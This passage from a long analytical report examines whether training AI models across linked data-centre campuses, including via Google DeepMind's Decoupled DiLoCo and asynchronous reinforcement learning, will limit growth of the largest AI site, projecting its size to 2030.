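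One campus can contain several clusters, so a cluster is not necessarily a separate site. Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 as a model trained in more than one location, but the number of sites, the distances between them and the efficiency are not public. ZenML mentions that larger runs in future might use semi-synchronous training, in which sites do not always wait for each other. This suggests that the GPT-4.5 run was fully synchronous, but ZenML's account is a secondary summary, which is weak evidence for a technical detail.

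Lockwood quotes a paper on power stabilisation, which he attributes to OpenAI, and the passage gives a hint about distance. It describes large synchronous jobs that run on machines close together and occupy most of a data centre "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Operators care about the grid because thousands of chips calculate and then wait in unison, so their power consumption rises and falls sharply. In a synchronous run across two sites, consumption at both would rise and fall at the same time. At Fairwater, Microsoft limits the swings by giving idle chips extra work, capping GPU power and storing energy on site.

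"The same grid" could mean one local utility or a much larger area. Wisconsin and Georgia both belong to the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that serves most of the eastern half of the country. The phrase therefore doesn't rule out long distances, but the paper's description of the machines as "co-located" makes neighbouring data centres more likely.

### The Stargate sites

OpenAI now has access to many sites that Microsoft does not own. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list eight Stargate sites, seven of them in five American states. The table gives the scheduled computing capacity from those data.

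| Stargate site | Location | Hardware owner | H100-equivalents (date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1.0 million (November 2026) |
| Shackelford | Texas | Oracle | 310,000 (January 2027) |
| Milam | Texas | SoftBank | no date yet |
| New Mexico | New Mexico | Oracle | no date yet |
| Michigan | Michigan | Oracle | no date yet |
| Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Oracle | no date yet |
| Lordstown | Ohio | SoftBank | no date yet |
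| UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 | 250,000 (December 2026), 2.0 million (January 2028) |

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of all eight sites but doesn't say whether OpenAI will link them for training or use each one separately. The number of owners is not a serious obstacle to linking them, because Oracle owns the hardware at five of the sites and its cloud business ran both data centres in NVIDIA's 1,000 km test.

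Geography makes some sites much easier to combine than others. Shackelford County borders the counties around Abilene, so a link between those two sites would be short, with a delay well under a millisecond. Together they would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, less than Colossus 2 alone. All three Texas sites are also in the area served by the state's own grid, which would fit the paper's description of jobs across several data centres. The site in the United Arab Emirates is the least likely partner, because gradients would have to cross more than 10,000 km, partly through undersea cables with far less capacity than a new route on land.

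The sizes of the individual sites suggest that OpenAI is not relying only on links between them. Abilene has about as much computing capacity as the two Fairwater sites had in the spring and summer of 2026, and the New Mexico site is due to have 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, far more than both Fairwater sites have now. Each could train a very large model on its own. They could also be used to serve users instead, and OpenAI may not have decided yet. Microsoft designed Fairwater so that it could move chips between training and serving users as demand changed, and OpenAI could do the same at the Stargate sites. A site that opens to serve users could join a training run later if it had enough fibre.

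## Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo and training with little traffic between sites

In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps and rarely exchanges updates, so sites with little fibre between them can share a training run. Google DeepMind published its method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023 and a version called Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. The company has used the new version to train a model across the United States over ordinary network connections. But that model had only 12 billion parameters, and other tests show that model quality tends to fall as the number of sites rises.

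### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for $H$ ordinary steps. The algorithm that turns gradients into updates during this phase is the inner optimizer.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only this net change.
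4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, combines the net changes and updates the shared model. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

With $M$ sites, the average net change and the new shared model are

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \Delta)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the shared parameters at the start of the round, and $\theta_m$ denotes site $m$'s parameters at the end. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better models with an outer optimizer that also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds (Nesterov momentum). If those rounds had also lowered the parameter, it could end up below 0.92.

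Unlike in synchronous training, the sites in DiLoCo calculate gradients for slightly different copies of the model after the first local step, and only experiments can show how much this matters. In the main test, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and computation. The comparison may favor DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned the outer optimizer but not the other training settings, even though the synchronous run used a batch eight times the usual size.

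### How much bandwidth it saves

Consider again a trillion-parameter model trained at Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. One exchange at 16 bits per parameter is 16 terabits in each direction, and the chips calculate for about 6.6 seconds per update. To keep the added time to 5 per cent, synchronous training needs a link of about 50 terabits per second (Tbps). If the sites exchange changes only once every 500 steps and spread the data evenly over that time, the link needs

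$$\frac{16 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{500 \times 6.6\ \text{s}} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}$$

or 4.8 gigabits per second (Gbps). The amount of data falls by a factor of 500, but the required bandwidth falls by a factor of about 10,000, because the link can transmit all the time instead of 5 per cent of the time.

The sites save this much bandwidth only if they keep training while the data travels. In the original DiLoCo they stop and wait, so a 4.8 Gbps link would double the length of the run. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues. *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 to 10 Gbps as the typical bandwidth between regions, so on this calculation a company could link two sites without laying any fibre.

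### What Decoupled DiLoCo changes

DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. Kim and colleagues measured this waiting in a small test with 16 workers of different speeds in four regions. With 32 local steps per round, the workers were idle 47.5 per cent of the time.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes most of this waiting. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version. In the team's tests, the exchange worked like this:

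- The software split the model into 24 fragments. Each learner sent one fragment per step, so each fragment went out once every 24 steps.
- The syncer combined the copies of the fragment that had arrived. It could go ahead with just one, but if there was time to spare it waited briefly for more. Learners that had processed more data counted for more.
- The updated fragment came back two steps later. The learner replaced its own version and carried on training.
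- If a learner failed, the others continued. After a long absence, it copied the current state from a healthy learner and rejoined.

The brief wait mattered in a test that mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, they did only 84 per cent of the work they could have done. When it didn't wait, the chips stayed busy but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the brief wait, the chips stayed busy and the score was 37.0. A run on mixed chips could use much more of the capacity at Google's Iowa and Nebraska campuses.

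Learners can also join for only part of a run. In another test, the team started with four learners and added 12 more for part of the time, to imitate chips that become free at night. The extra learners shortened training by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for conventional training with the same extra chips. A company could use this method to add sites that normally serve users to a training run when demand is low.

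### Which results are real and which are simulated

The 12-billion-parameter run used real hardware in distant regions, with three learners in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, that the bandwidth between the regions was 2 to 5 Gbps and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

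That factor is plausible. A full 16-bit gradient for this model is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at those speeds. An average fragment takes 2 to 4 seconds, and the chips keep working while it is sent. But the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve enough bandwidth for it. NVIDIA's synchronous run over 1,000 km lost only about 4 per cent of its speed. Google DeepMind published no quality scores for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the run shows that the method is fast over slow links but doesn't show whether the model was good.

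The announcement also gives the bandwidth needed across eight data centres as 0.84 Gbps for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbps for conventional training. Both figures come from simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and chips that calculate 95 per cent of the time. The lower figure also assumes that the learners compress their changes to 4 bits per parameter. Even at 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbps, one-sixtieth of the conventional requirement. Compression can't go much further, because in a training test 2-bit changes increased the model's error by 32 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent for 4-bit changes.

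A second simulation covers hardware failures. It assumes each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's estimate implies a similar rate, one every 30 seconds, for Epoch AI's 10 GW cluster. The table gives the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
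|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Conventional, continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Decoupled DiLoCo would get about 1.5 times as much useful work from the same hardware as software that continues without the failed chips (88 per cent against 58 per cent). Google already used such software to train Gemini 2.5, so this comparison is fairer than the one in Douillard's announcement, which sets 88 per cent against 27 per cent.

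Eight learners on one campus would contain failures just as well as eight learners in different states, so Decoupled DiLoCo could also make very large single sites more practical.

To test quality, the team trained real models, in some cases simulating failures during training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 64.1 per cent on average, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training. In shorter runs with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the two methods scored about equally on text, but Decoupled DiLoCo was 0.8 to 2.1 points behind on images at every size. The short training may explain the gap. When the team trained the smallest model on 50 times as much data, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher on both text and images.

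### How quality depends on the number of sites

The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a millionth of Epoch AI's 10 GW run, so any claim about frontier models depends on how the results change with size. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tuned synchronous training and DiLoCo at seven model sizes, with DiLoCo exchanging updates every 30 steps. The table gives DiLoCo's prediction error relative to synchronous training at three of those sizes.

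| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. With two copies of the model, it had disappeared at 2.4 billion parameters, and Charles and colleagues also found no penalty in runs with 4 and 10 billion. With eight copies, there was still a penalty at the largest size in the table.

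Making up even a 1 per cent difference in error takes a lot of extra computation. From the same data, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. Its rough extrapolation to 10,000 copies implies that a run would need six times as much computation for the same result. The same rule gives a factor of 1.8 for the 23 sites of the 10 GW design. This is probably too high for a model of that size, because the penalty shrinks as models grow, but nobody has published a test near that size.

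More recent work has not removed the penalty. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compared low-communication methods on up to 128 workers, and every method got worse as the number of workers rose. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the time between exchanges. It needed 73 exchanges where DiLoCo used 100, and had slightly less error. Training with an exchange at every step still had about 2 per cent less error than AutoLoCo.

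For a company that can build its own network, fibre is therefore usually the better investment. The buildings and racks in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would cost about $240 billion. If low-communication training wasted 5 per cent of their computing power, the loss would be worth $12 billion, about three times the cost of the network even with generous spending on transponders. Low-communication training makes more sense while a company waits for permits to lay fibre, or when failures waste more computing time than it would take to make up for the method's lower quality.

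### Longer intervals and smaller sites

Longer intervals between exchanges also reduce quality. In Douillard and colleagues' original experiments, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that long intervals require more training data to reach the same quality. In their test, DiLoCo reached a given quality fastest with 32 local steps between exchanges.

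Copies of a large model may need to exchange updates more often than copies of a small one. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), an interval of 1,000 steps between exchanges had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Charles and colleagues found that larger models cope better with more copies, but they used an interval of 30 steps. The two results are compatible if larger models handle extra sites better but long intervals worse.

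The 500-step interval in the bandwidth example is therefore optimistic for a frontier model. At Google DeepMind's interval of 24 steps, the trillion-parameter model would need about 100 Gbps between the two Fairwater sites, and the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design would need about 10 Tbps on each link. Both figures assume 16 bits per parameter. They are about one five-hundredth of what synchronous training needs, but far above the 2 to 5 Gbps that was enough for 12 billion parameters. At frontier scale, the sites would probably still need dedicated capacity, though a few wavelengths on an existing cable might provide it.

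As in synchronous training, each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model and its training state. For a trillion parameters, that is 8 to 20 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 100 to 250 H100s. But a site that small would contribute little to a run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and it would add another copy for the outer optimizer to reconcile.

Low-communication training reduces the need for fibre between sites, but a company that relies on it should still prefer a few large sites to many small ones. Two 1 GW sites would need only two copies of the model, while twenty 100 MW sites would need at least twenty.

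### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at problems don't have to exchange gradients. They need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text and scores, which use very little bandwidth.

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips that generate outputs can use an old copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, that copy is often 2 to 5 steps old, so the chips can keep generating while a new one is being sent. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is 8 terabits, so a site would need about 13 Gbps to receive a new copy every ten minutes, however many chips it had. It would also need less memory than a site that trains, because it doesn't run an optimizer.

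Generating attempts can take most of the computation. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training, partly because the software discarded groups of attempts that contained nothing to learn from. At that ratio, 80 per cent of the work in this phase can happen away from the main site.

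The effect on a whole training run depends on how much of its computing goes to reinforcement learning, which frontier developers rarely disclose. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, 40 per cent of the run could move to sites with modest connections if reinforcement learning made up half of it, but only 8 per cent if it made up a tenth. A growing share would weaken the case for one very large training site, because a company could add capacity for generating model outputs wherever it had power.

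However, developers don't necessarily choose to spread this work across sites. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in one facility. A company with a big enough campus may still find it simpler to do everything there.

### Volunteer training over the public internet

Volunteer projects connect contributors' computers over the public internet. These computers are much less reliable than a company's own sites and have far slower connections. Epoch AI gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

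Many home computers also lack the memory for a full copy of a large model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used pipeline parallelism to divide an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, so that each contributor's machine held only one. The software compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained the model, called Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens. The run continued even though machines left it 607 times. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a run on H100s in a data centre.

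In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that volunteer training was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because such projects gather too little computing power. It expected bandwidth to be a lesser obstacle, since developers can exchange data rarely and compress it. The largest volunteer runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4, a leading model from xAI. Epoch AI estimated that volunteer runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

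Epoch AI also doubts that volunteer projects can keep growing that fast. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, could have done a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the runs that produced the frontier models of 2023. A network with as much hardware, by value, as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier run in 2025 but only about one-seventeenth of Epoch AI's 10 GW run. Such a network would also need a way to pay its contributors, as Bitcoin does. Companies that already have that much computing power have little reason to use the public internet, because they can build more efficient data centres.

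Pluralis-8B fits this forecast. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than half the 6 × 10²² used for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Avraham and colleagues made it easier for people with ordinary graphics cards to take part, but their run did not bring volunteer training closer in size to frontier training.

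## What the cases show about the size of the largest site to 2030

Training across several campuses has had no visible effect so far on the growth of the largest AI site. The companies that train this way have kept enlarging their biggest sites, and a shortage of power explains the slower growth expected in 2028 at least as well as multi-campus training does. Depending on the growth rate after 2028, the largest site would have between 2 and 20 GW of IT power at the end of 2030. The evidence best supports 3 to 7 GW, and multi-campus training is most likely to limit the largest site's growth near the top of that range.

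### The cases side by side

The last column of the table gives the computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, of the largest site each company owned or used. The figures come from Epoch AI's June 2026 series.

| Case | Distance | Scale shown | Synchronous | Disclosed frontier model | Company's largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 4,800 km ring | Calculation only | Yes | No | Not applicable |
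| NVIDIA's test | 1,000 km | 3,072 GPUs | Yes | No | Oracle, the host, later opened Abilene (1.0 million) |
| Google's Gemini runs | Not published | Several groups of up to 8,960 chips | Yes | Yes | 80,000 (August 2024) to 310,000 (May 2026) |
| Microsoft's Fairwater sites | 1,130 km | No run reported | Apparently intended | No | 150,000 (March 2025) to 740,000 (June 2026) |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Not published | Several data centres | Probably | Yes | 150,000 (March 2025) to 1.0 million (November 2026) |
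| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | Across the United States | 12 billion parameters | No | No | As for Gemini |

No case combines a known long distance between campuses with a disclosed frontier model. A company choosing between one 2 GW campus and two 1 GW campuses in different states would therefore have to rely mainly on calculation or its own unpublished tests, which is a good reason to keep the single campus as an option.

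### Linked clusters compared with the largest site

Dividing the capacity of the largest linked cluster by that of the largest site shows how much linking adds beyond a single site. The January 2025 row assumes that Google had connected its Iowa and Nebraska campuses.

| Date | Linked cluster | Largest site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Google, Iowa and Nebraska: 257,000 | Colossus 1: 100,000 | 2.6 |
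| July 2026 | Fairwater pair: 1,215,000 | Colossus 2: 1,112,000 | 1.09 |
| Late February 2027, second Wisconsin building open | Fairwater pair: 1,658,000 | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 | 1.12 |
| Late February 2027, second Wisconsin building late | Fairwater pair: 1,215,000 | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 | 0.82 |

The last row is the more likely case for early 2027, because Microsoft expects to complete the second building in 2028. A ratio below 1 means the owner of the largest site could run a bigger job on one campus than Microsoft could on two.

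The July 2026 ratio is well within the error of the estimates. It would rise to about 1.4 if Microsoft had also connected its Goodyear and Osmium sites. It would fall below 1 soon afterwards if Elon Musk's count of the chips at Colossus 2 is right. According to TechRadar's *SpaceX säger sig kunna bygga mer datorkapacitet än Google gjort*, he said the site was using 550,000 GPUs on 25 September. If each GPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though the mix of chips is unclear.

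### Does linking replace large sites or add to them?

If linking campuses is a substitute for building larger ones, a company that knows how to link them should stop enlarging its biggest site at some convenient size and open more sites like it. Its largest site would fall behind those of its competitors, and its linked cluster would grow relative to that site. If companies link campuses in addition to building larger ones, the company should take all the power it can get at each location and connect the sites, and its largest site would grow about as fast as its competitors' largest sites.

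Microsoft's case fits addition, because its largest site grew nearly fivefold between March 2025 and June 2026, while the record for the world's largest site rose 5.5-fold between February 2025 and July 2026. Microsoft also plans the steepest increase. Its largest site had 636 MW of IT power in late 2026, and its Wisconsin campus is due to have 2,263 MW, or 3.6 times as much. On Epoch AI's list, the largest sites of Amazon and SpaceXAI, which are not in the table of cases, are due to grow by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Microsoft's planned increase is steeper partly because it is starting from a smaller site.

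Epoch AI expects the two companies with the most ambitious plans for linking campuses, OpenAI and Microsoft, to have the world's three largest sites in 2030. Its ranking, reproduced in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, puts OpenAI's New Mexico site first with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's Shackelford site in Texas second with 4.6 million, and Microsoft's Wisconsin campus third with 4.5 million.

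Google better fits the idea that training across several campuses replaces growth at the largest site if only operating sites count. Its largest operating site grew about fourfold between August 2024 and May 2026, while the largest site in the world grew more than eightfold. But Google's much larger Fort Wayne project was already under way in those years. Epoch AI's entries for Fort Wayne begin in September 2024.

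The largest site has also grown faster than the largest linked cluster, the opposite of what we would expect if linked campuses were replacing large single sites. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the largest site grew 11-fold and the largest linked cluster less than fivefold. The starting figure for Google is uncertain, but even using Epoch AI's lower estimate of 183,000, the cluster grew only 6.6-fold.

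Estimates of the finished size of two planned campuses have fallen, but this is poor evidence that linking campuses is replacing large sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus and Meta's Hyperion would each have the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete. The later ranking in Kiplinger gives 4.5 million for Wisconsin and 4.1 million for Hyperion. Between the two estimates, however, Meta raised its own target for Hyperion from 2 GW to 5 GW, according to ServerNews' *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (2026). The estimates probably fell because Epoch AI changed its assumptions about chips or about which phases to count.

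### Scarce power can cause both

A slowdown in 2028 would not by itself show that linking campuses had caused it. Suppose that utilities can supply only 500 MW at any one location for the next three years. The largest sites would stop growing, and companies that wanted more computing power would link several of them. Linking would spread as site growth slowed, but the power limit would have caused both.

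Power is scarce in the United States, but a national shortage does not stop a rich company from securing one very good location. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) reports that the median American power project waits about five years between requesting a grid connection and starting operation, up from under two years a decade ago. US data centres used 100 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2023 than in 2018, while the country's total generation rose by only 2.3 terawatt-hours. The paper's conclusion that no single site can reliably supply large-scale training nevertheless goes too far. Amazon and SpaceXAI each passed 900 MW of IT power at a single site in the first half of 2026.

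How companies use the power available to them is better evidence of whether they still want larger sites. Meta has finished buildings at Prometheus that it cannot switch on, as a company short of power would. If a company no longer wanted larger sites, it would turn down power it could have had or leave land with a good grid connection empty. None of the companies in the table has publicly done either.

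Linking campuses could still slow the growth of the largest site in a way that is hard to detect. A company that can use a second location has less reason to outbid others for a rare 2 GW grid connection or to build its own power plant, and the resulting smaller site would look just like one limited by a power shortage. The Fairwater sites suggest a rough upper limit of 9 per cent on this effect for mid-2026, but the effect could grow as large connections become harder to get.

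### Reasons to enlarge one site and reasons to spread

A single campus is easier to build and run than several. The developer needs one set of permits and has to find skilled workers and materials in only one place. Epoch AI suggests that one 5 GW data centre might also cost less than five of 1 GW.

One large campus is also safer if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method with heavy traffic between chips may work only on a campus. The growth of reinforcement learning favours linking sites, but if researchers found a better method that needed much more traffic, the owner of a linked cluster could not use it across sites. Epoch AI gives this as one reason that companies plan very large campuses. For example, the developer Crusoe says it designed a 1.8 GW project in Wyoming so that it could grow to 10 GW.

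However, it is quicker to find a few hundred megawatts in each of several places than several gigawatts in one. Requests to connect more than 200 MW to the American grid take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI. Avoiding even part of that wait is worth using a link between campuses that makes a 100-day training run five days longer.

Utilities have their own reasons to prefer smaller customers. To serve a very large site, a utility must invest in transmission lines, and it could lose that money if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt. Several smaller sites in different regions need less new equipment, and utilities could more easily find other customers for the power.

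These considerations matter at different sizes. The head of the utility NextEra said in 2024 that some locations could readily support a 1 GW site but that 5 GW would "take some work". The highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus on grid power would need new lines. Large projects also attract more opposition. In Utah, protests and lawsuits have delayed the Stratos data centre. It could eventually use 9 GW, more than the whole state uses now, according to Kiplinger, though its backers say it would begin with 1.5 GW.

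Companies can sometimes generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre that planned to generate more than 1 GW off the grid, but Colossus 2 now has 89 gas turbines that could produce about 2.5 GW, according to TechRadar. Environmental limits will eventually cut the permitted output to about 1.24 GW, and by July 2027 SpaceX must phase out the turbines it runs under a temporary permit. The company expects another 1.2 GW from the grid, and analysts think it will still need 300 MW more. So even the company that has built fastest at a single site is close to the limit of the power available there.

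### When will one site be too small for the largest run?

Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and link sites only when they have no other option. For totals above 10 GW, it expects them to use clusters of sites ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

In November 2025, Epoch AI judged that companies would probably not need to link sites for training in the next two years. It estimated that Grok 4 had used about 100,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that the requirement would grow fivefold a year:

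$$100{,}000 \times 5^2 = 2.5\ \text{million H100-equivalents in late 2027}$$

Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was due to have about twice that. Epoch AI added that companies might still link sites to use spare power wherever they found it.

The judgement has held for its first year. The same calculation gives 500,000 H100-equivalents by late 2026, about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2. The second year is less certain, because the Wisconsin campus will not be complete before May 2028. Colossus 2 would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if SpaceXAI fills its planned 1,531 MW with chips like those it has now, and Google's Goodnight site would have 2.0 million if it opens on schedule. Only the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, due in November 2027 with 3.5 million, would be large enough for a run on the fivefold trend at the end of 2027. If that campus opens late, such a run would need more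 than one site, even if the run's developer could use every chip at the largest one.

Developers could also reduce the number of chips they need by training for longer. The think tank IFP calculated in 2024 that a training run of more than about 14 months makes no sense, because the developer would do better to wait for newer chips and software. Even at that length, and with chips working at their theoretical peak, the required computing speed would fall by a factor of 11 at most. Fivefold annual growth would use up this saving in 18 months.

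Patel and colleagues took the opposite view to Epoch AI, writing in September 2024 that synchronous training at a single site was "reaching a breaking point" and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already moving to several campuses. Microsoft gives a similar reason for the Fairwater network. But the largest site has grown more than tenfold since then, so the breaking point was at least two years further away than they suggested.

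The disagreement is mostly about timing. Patel and colleagues predicted that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would become larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, and that Microsoft and OpenAI would link several very large campuses. Epoch AI also expects linked clusters to include sites of several gigawatts. Neither forecast supports the idea that linking replaces large sites.

### What else the computers at a site do

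A site can keep growing even if no training run needs all of it, because most AI computing goes to other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27 per cent went on serving customers, and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share for customers was up to 44 per cent.

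The final training run that produces a released model is only a small part of research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

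Together these figures suggest how large a site OpenAI needed for training. If final runs still took 9.6 per cent of research computing in 2025, they took about 5 per cent of the company's total. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Suppose it had done a whole year's final training in one 100-day run:

$$1.74\ \text{million} \times 0.5 \times 0.096 \times \frac{365}{100} \approx 305{,}000\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

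The largest site in the world had 470,000 at the time. The calculation overstates the computing available, because OpenAI's fleet was much smaller for most of 2025. It would understate the need if the share of computing used for final training had risen since 2024. The result is still consistent with Pilz and colleagues' finding that the largest systems were much faster than the largest known runs required.

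Site size has tracked total demand for computing more closely. The largest site in the world had about 26 per cent as much capacity as OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 and 27 per cent at the end of 2025, although OpenAI used neither site. Two dates are weak evidence, but builders have an obvious reason to enlarge their sites when customers want more computing of every kind.

Much of that demand comes from outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers, including OpenAI, probably used less than half. Some very large campuses have several tenants. QTS Richmond in Virginia has 921 MW in 16 buildings, and Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* uses local permits to identify Meta and Microsoft as the main tenants. The campus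 is due to more than double in size by 2030, but there is no sign that one training run will use all of it.

Even Colossus 2 depends partly on a tenant. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic left and nobody replaced it, SpaceXAI would have less reason to expand its sites, however well training across campuses worked.

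### Three projections to the end of 2030

The projections begin with the largest site on Epoch AI's list for 2028, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, with 2,263 MW of IT power in mid-May. The end of 2030 is 2.63 years later. If the record grows by a factor of $g$ each year, then

$$P_{2030} = 2.263\ \text{GW} \times g^{2.63}$$

The pipeline rate is 1.5-fold growth a year, which Epoch AI found by fitting the planned sites separately. The rate since 2024 is 2.3-fold a year. The cost column uses $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI gave as typical in November 2025. Using the $38 billion in its *Methodology* instead would lower the cost of each site by about a seventh.

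| Growth after May 2028 | Annual factor | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Cost of the 2030 site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW | $100 billion |
| Pipeline rate | 1.5 | 2.9 GW | 6.6 GW | $290 billion |
| Rate since 2024 | 2.3 | 3.8 GW | 20 GW | $890 billion |

Delays at the Wisconsin campus would lower all three projections for 2030. If New Carlisle, with 1,925 MW, were the largest site at the end of 2028, they would be 1.9, 4.3 and 10 GW.

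The largest site is very unlikely to keep growing through 2030 at the rate it has since 2024. A 20 GW campus would need about as much power as three of the largest transmission corridors carry. It would also cost about as much as all the computing contracts named in Anthropic's filing, which run until 2036 and which Tom's Hardware values at roughly $800 billion.

Zero growth is also unlikely, because several companies plan larger sites. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would have about 3.3 GW with all 15 of its additional buildings. The 5 GW planned for Meta's Hyperion probably includes cooling, which would leave about 4.2 GW of IT power. Sweezy (2026), in *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject*, puts the cost of Hyperion at over $50 billion. That is far too little to include chips for 4.2 GW, but it is close to the $58 billion that everything except IT hardware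 would cost at Epoch AI's estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt. If the published sum covers only the buildings and power equipment, Meta still has to pay for most of the computers.

These plans suggest that the largest site will be at least about 3 GW in 2030, if at least one company comes close to completing its plan. Transmission limits and cost make a site larger than 7 GW unlikely.

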